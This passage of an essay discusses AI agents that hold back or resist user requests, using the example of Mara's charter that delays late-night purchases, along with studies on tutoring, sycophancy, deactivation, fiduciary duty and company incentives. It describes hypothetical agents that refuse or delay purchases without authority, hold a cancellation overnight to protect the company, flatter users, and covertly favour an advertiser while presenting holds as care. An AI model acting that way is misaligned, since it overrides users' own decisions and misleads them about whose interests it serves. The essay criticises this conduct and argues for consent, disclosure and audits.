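Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) nevertheless argue in *Antagonistic AI* for systems that are deliberately rude, critical or interrupting. They say developers have come to equate good AI with polite, servile AI, although people have long used harsh criticism, debate and uncomfortable exercises to test their ideas and toughen themselves. When one of the researchers described a personal difficulty to an ordinary model, it offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept them talking without making them feel better. A flippant chatbot asked why they were even thinking about this, and they put down the phone and got on with other things.

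They also ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic systems. One team's idea, Holmes.ai, would monitor a person's phone and step in sarcastically when the person was about to overspend on food deliveries. Apart from the sarcasm, this is close to what Mara wants. The participants never built it or tested it on anyone, and Cai and colleagues say they offer no rigorous evidence that such systems work. They also ask when restricting bad behaviour starts to take away real enjoyment. In their trials, one model told a user that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

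Cai and colleagues would allow antagonism only with informed consent, in a suitable context and with a clear explanation of its purpose, and they want an emergency stop that works at any moment. This stop can coexist with Mara's notice period if it ends the sarcasm without releasing the payment. Otherwise, she could use it at 11.40 to get her money. She may need a day's delay to keep to her rule, but the insults don't need to continue during that time.

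### Honesty without a veto

Sycophancy is mainly a fault in what an agent tells people, and the remedy is to tell them the truth. An agent that told Mara the coat breaks her rule and leaves her £300 for the rest of the month, and then paid when she said yes, would be neither sycophantic nor resistant. To hold her money, it would still need her charter, because flattery being bad for her doesn't give it the right to make her decisions.

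Under Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, an AI that replaces a person's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, however good its intentions, just as a flattering AI does. Denton and colleagues also don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of long-term welfare. They ask developers to state whose welfare a system promotes, over what period and by which values. Mara answers much of this in her own words in her agent's charter.

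An agent can also be sycophantic when a person asks for a stricter rule. Suppose Mara feels guilty and proposes lowering her limit from £200 to £20, and the agent praises her discipline and makes the change. It has told her what she wanted to hear. An honest agent would mention that she made nine purchases above £20 last month and was later glad of eight of them.

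## What users reward, what helps them and who is paying

An agent that holds back for Mara's benefit is worth having only if holding back does help people. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in education. A student who wants the answer now usually also wants to pass the exam, and the exam measures the benefit without relying on the student's opinion.

### Hints instead of answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four maths sessions, some students practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or a tutor version with instructions to give hints and keep back the answer. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without help. An earlier version of the paper,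 *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives these results, with each tool's estimated effect added to the average score without AI:

| | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Students most often asked it, "What is the answer?" The chatbot was right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues concluded that its mistakes did less damage than students' habit of relying on it for answers. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which makes relying on them more tempting.

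The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did no better in the exam than those who had only a textbook. It did prevent the harm, though the hints may not be the only reason, because the tutor also had the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes.

A chess experiment comes closer than the maths study to testing restriction alone. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 students the same AI tips at key moments for twelve weeks. The only difference between the groups was a button that let some students ask for more help at any time. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%. The students with the button knew they relied on it too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last. They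 also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that asking for help made the games less rewarding.

These students resemble Mara more than the maths students do, because they could see themselves lapsing and carried on. Strong players were as vulnerable as beginners. Help did harm on problems that were hard but within a student's reach, and made little difference on very easy or very hard ones. An agent that always held back would therefore withhold a lot of harmless help.

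Even a few minutes of AI help can leave people doing worse on their own afterward. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments. In the second, 585 people worked through fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then did three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Most people with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although both groups had done about equally well on a pretest.

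### When free access works better

Other experiments have found that unrestricted AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though chance might explain that gap.

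Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things. Only 9% had it simply do the work. Their essays were much better than those of students without AI, but that advantage had disappeared a week later, when everyone wrote another essay without help. Perhaps the Turkish students would also have gained from an ordinary chatbot if they had asked it for explanations.

Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards studying with an AI tool instead of having it do the work. In four of them, including the Turkish one, test scores were 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher than with free use of the same tool. (A rise of 0.2 would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.) The other two found no clear gain. In one, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance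 stopped some students from pasting in their questions but did not raise their exam scores.

Companies now market this kind of steering as a feature. ChatGPT's study mode guides students through a problem and checks their understanding. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports on a trial with over 300 college students. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary web resources, but there was no distinguishable difference in neuroscience. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial can't show whether study mode's restraint helped or whether ordinary ChatGPT would have done just as well.

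The most awkward result for Mara's overnight hold comes from Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes with an economics text. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another had to read alone for ten minutes first, and a third had no AI. Students with free access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without AI. Students who had to wait did not score significantly higher than the group without AI, although the researchers had expected the wait to help. Students with free access also scored 0.21 standard deviations above those who had to wait, but this difference was only marginally significant.

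The students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while those with free access started slowly and asked more as they went along. Students seem to have known when they needed help, so the delay mostly hindered them. The tutor helped most among students who said they were not prone to procrastination or distraction. A delay may hinder those students but help people like the chess students.

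Together, the experiments support withholding help that would replace the effort a person needs to make, but not withholding help in general. This is easier to judge in education than in shopping, because everyone agrees on what the exam is for, whereas Mara may reasonably decide that she wants the coat more than the savings. Students did not write the restriction themselves in any of these experiments, and they had no way to lift it.

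Restricting AI might also help people who never give in to temptation. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models a researcher who chooses between a quick project and a longer one with a larger but later reward. As in Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, AI can leave the researcher worse off just by being available. But the model also shows that AI can lead people to acquire more skill, so it doesn't justify restricting AI for everyone.

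### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied how AI use affects the parts of a person's life that exams can't measure. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for fourteen days for about half of them and for one day for the rest.

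The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt more supported. The gap in time spent socialising grew during the fortnight, but its average over the whole period was not statistically significant. Mood, wider well-being and working hours did not change significantly.

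Some people said they had asked their families for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues, where they would normally have asked AI. But 42% of the written answers mentioned little or no change in social life. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so expectations may have influenced the results. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the fourteen-day group dropped out before the final survey, although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for this.

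The experiment removed AI altogether, so it does not test an assistant that resists by questioning or declining requests. Participants had also agreed to go without AI in return for payment, $80 for the full fortnight. If Mara's agent refused to suggest a recipe, she might ring her mother, or she might use a search engine and be annoyed. Zhao and colleagues want designers to make assistants that support contact between people, and do not recommend giving up AI.

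The study does show that convenience can have a downside that people would miss by judging one request at a time. Asking ChatGPT for a recipe is sensible, and a user would rightly give the answer a thumbs up. But her rating doesn't reflect the conversation she would have had if she had asked her mother instead.

The extension blocked 36 addresses, so participants couldn't easily replace ChatGPT with a rival. Mara can.

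### Why the helpful agent may lose customers

In the earlier example, Mara values the £900 purchase at +9 units of satisfaction at 11.40. If her agent holds the payment and switching to a more compliant one is less than 9 units of bother, she will switch. A week earlier, she would have given up as much as 21 units to be stopped. An agent company is therefore more likely to get paid for restraint if it charges her in advance, while she is calm, than if it earns a fee on each purchase. Even then, only customers who expect to lapse will see a reason to pay, and few people have bought commitment devices at any price.

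Customers may not notice which product is better for them. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less. The chess students did notice, but still asked for more help. So neither good reviews nor self-knowledge would reliably lead people to the agent that helps them most.

A company's own measurements have the same weakness. As earlier sections described, people gave higher than average approval to conversations that might disempower them, and use of a product can rise while its benefit falls. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward more interaction, even when less would be better for the user. An answer's effect on someone's savings or marriage may take months to appear, and by then it is hard to tell which of hundreds of answers caused it.

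Schrage, who wants agents to question their users' late-night orders, concedes that obedient agents may win the market. He expects people who use them to report rising satisfaction and productivity, and thinks both gains will be real. But he also thinks these users' judgement will get worse, and nobody is measuring that.

In the Turkish experiment, students with the tutor that gave hints had just solved far more practice problems than anyone else, and they believed they had done significantly better in the exam, although they hadn't. Their belief is encouraging because it suggests that a product can hold something back without feeling worse to use. Mara's agent might likewise keep her as a customer if it showed her savings growing, and not only the purchases it had delayed.

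### A duty of loyalty

One response is to change what companies owe their users. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes a fiduciary duty that would in practice fall on the companies behind conversational agents. The paper bases this duty on how the products present themselves. Unlike an ordinary tool, a system that sounds like a trusted adviser and knows a user's secrets invites the kind of reliance that the law already protects elsewhere.

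The duty of loyalty would forbid a company from profiting at the user's expense without consent. A platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when a user asked about small-business loans. A company could not sell private information in ways that harmed the user. It could still try to keep people engaged, but not in ways that harmed their well-being.

The duty to act in a user's best interests is more contentious, because an agent might use it to overrule people. The paper argues that a fiduciary should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. It could refuse to help with something illegal or highly unethical, but it could still guide a user to tobacco or gambling, with a warning or a helpline number. The paper suggests basing refusal on how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. It leaves the exact line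 to be worked out case by case.

By those considerations, refusing to buy Mara's coat would be far from justified. The harm is moderate and gradual, and it falls only on her. A fiduciary agent would probably mention the savings rule and then buy the coat, unless she had written a charter. Loyalty doesn't determine which of her two instructions the agent should follow, but loyalty rules can still be useful. For example, a law could require companies to disclose who pays them without addressing whether Mara should have the coat.

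### Training for what happens later

Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Ordinary training on people's preferences would remain the default for work such as coding and summarising.

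Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer, and a rater would reasonably prefer it. If the assistant gives that answer every few days for two months, the user may put off facing the truth, and ratings of individual answers would not reflect that harm.

They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheap to expensive:

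- Developers could score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes.
- They could train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a reward.
- They could follow people up and compare whole conversations, preferring those that ended in less regret or more clarity.

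Critics could object that such a mode would impose its designers' idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a short reason whenever it pushed back, and be free to override it or leave it. They admit that some paternalism would remain because defaults and labels still steer people, and they want outsiders to be able to audit these too. Critics could also object that follow-ups would be intrusive. The paper's answer is that companies should collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree.

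This answers most of the worry about autonomy. But if Mara can turn the coach back into a concierge at 11.40, the coach can only talk to her. She would still need the notice period in her charter to be held to any commitment.

An agent rewarded for reducing regret might just make Mara care less about her savings, which is the danger Carroll and colleagues described. A follow-up question can't easily reveal this. Some firms may also be tempted to advertise a well-being mode without training for it. Anderson and colleagues want any provider that markets such a mode to state what it trains the mode for and how it tests it.

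### Who pays, and who benefits from restraint

So far, the company has been tempted to give in to users too easily. But restraint can also be profitable, and the company can then use "for your own good" as an excuse. Who gains from restraint depends largely on who pays for the system.

**The user.** Suppose Mara cancels her subscription at ten to midnight. Her agent reminds her that she wanted protection from late-night decisions, and says it will process the cancellation in the morning. Her charter doesn't authorize this delay, because it covers only payments from her savings for things she wants. She bears the loss if she buys the coat and regrets it, but the company bears the loss if she cancels. An agent should not apply her rule to a decision when its maker is the one who stands to lose.

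A less obvious conflict arises when a company earns a percentage of its customers' savings, which gives it a reason to treat every withdrawal as a lapse. Its agent may be right about Mara's coat but too strict with customers in general. A flat fee would remove this incentive, though the company would still want to keep her as a customer.

An employer that pays for the agent is usually also a principal. A rule that flags vendor renewals above 5% protects the employer's money, and the employer can impose it openly as a condition of the job, but it shouldn't present the rule as help with the employee's self-control.

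The agent Schrage designed would collect data that could help employees but could also be used to monitor them. It would record how often people accept its recommendations unchanged. A chief financial officer who revises one in seventeen accepts about 94% of them. Schrage points out that this rate could come from an expert who trusts a good tool or from a tired person who has stopped paying attention. Employees might find the figure useful, but they would have good reason to fear a manager seeing it, especially alongside the time of each decision.

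He therefore says employees should write their own charters. The employer may check that a charter exists, that the employee really agreed to it and that departures from it are visible, but may not dictate its contents. He also calls for rules on consent, data ownership and permitted uses of the data. Without these rules, he warns, the system would turn into Taylorism, the close measurement and control of workers that Frederick Taylor made famous.

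Even this gives the employer a record of every time an employee broke a personal rule at 11pm, which is revealing no matter who wrote the rule. It would be safer if the employer saw only departures from company rules and the record of personal ones stayed with the employee. An employee may also find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" charter when the person offering it decides on promotions.

**A parent.** Parents may overrule a young child without the child's consent. They need no charter to limit a ten-year-old's spending, for example, so an agent for a child can be paternalistic in a way that Mara's can't. But the law also treats parents as fiduciaries, who must use this power for the child's benefit. An agent that held back a 16-year-old's purchases and also passed the teenager's private messages to the parent would be using the spending limit as cover for surveillance.

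The company's incentives are also different here, because it has to please the parent. Reports and alerts may reassure a worried parent without helping the teenager. Openness matters more because the teenager usually can't leave. The agent should say what it blocks and what it passes on to the parent, and the limits should loosen with age. A school is in a similar position to the parent. The Turkish students didn't choose which AI they got, but everyone could at least see from their exam results whether the school's choice had helped.

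If Mara's agent is free because an advertiser, say a clothing retailer, funds it, the retailer would like her to spend. The agent could subtly favour the retailer by holding her orders from rival shops overnight, supposedly to protect her savings, while letting the retailer's orders through. She might take each hold as care and even be grateful for it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* warns that an assistant could currently favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. It argues from incentives and does not measure how often this happens.

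### Keeping restraint honest

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to provide. Mara should know who pays for her agent, what its developer trained it to achieve and whether the company earns more when she spends or when she saves. This would help her choose an agent, but it would help less at 11.40, because she could know that a retailer funds the agent and still not know whether tonight's hold has anything to do with the retailer.

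Terms she writes herself address that more directly. Her charter specifies an amount and a type of payment, so she can check whether a hold falls within those limits. An agent with a general instruction to "support her financial well-being" could justify almost anything. But most people will start from the company's template, and many will keep whatever it contains, as people did in the pension studies. The template should therefore leave the choices that affect the company's income blank and require the customer to fill them in.

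A company has less to gain from being too strict if users can leave freely. Mara must be able to cancel at once, at any hour, and take her charter and payment history to another agent. If leaving meant losing two years of records about which purchases she regretted, she might stay with an agent she no longer trusted. This leaves a loophole at 11.40, but it is worth accepting because a company that could stop her from leaving would have much less reason to serve her well. Being able to leave protects employees and children far less, so they must rely more on limits on what the agent records.

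Some abuses are visible only across many customers, so Mara couldn't detect them from her own account, and outside audits are necessary. Suppose an auditor finds that the retailer's agent holds 30% of large orders placed with other shops but only 5% of those placed with the retailer, and that customers regret the two kinds of purchase equally often. Regret can't explain the difference, so the agent is probably protecting the retailer's sales.

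Auditors should also repeat their tests. Anderson and colleagues want providers to run the same scenarios after each major update, to see whether the model has become more flattering or more withholding, and to compare which groups of people it challenges. An update could make an agent stricter with poorer customers without anyone at the company intending it. To detect this, an auditor needs detailed records of what people buy and when they give in, which are among the most sensitive an agent holds. Customers should be able to decide whether their records are included, and the company that pays for the audit should not choose the sample.
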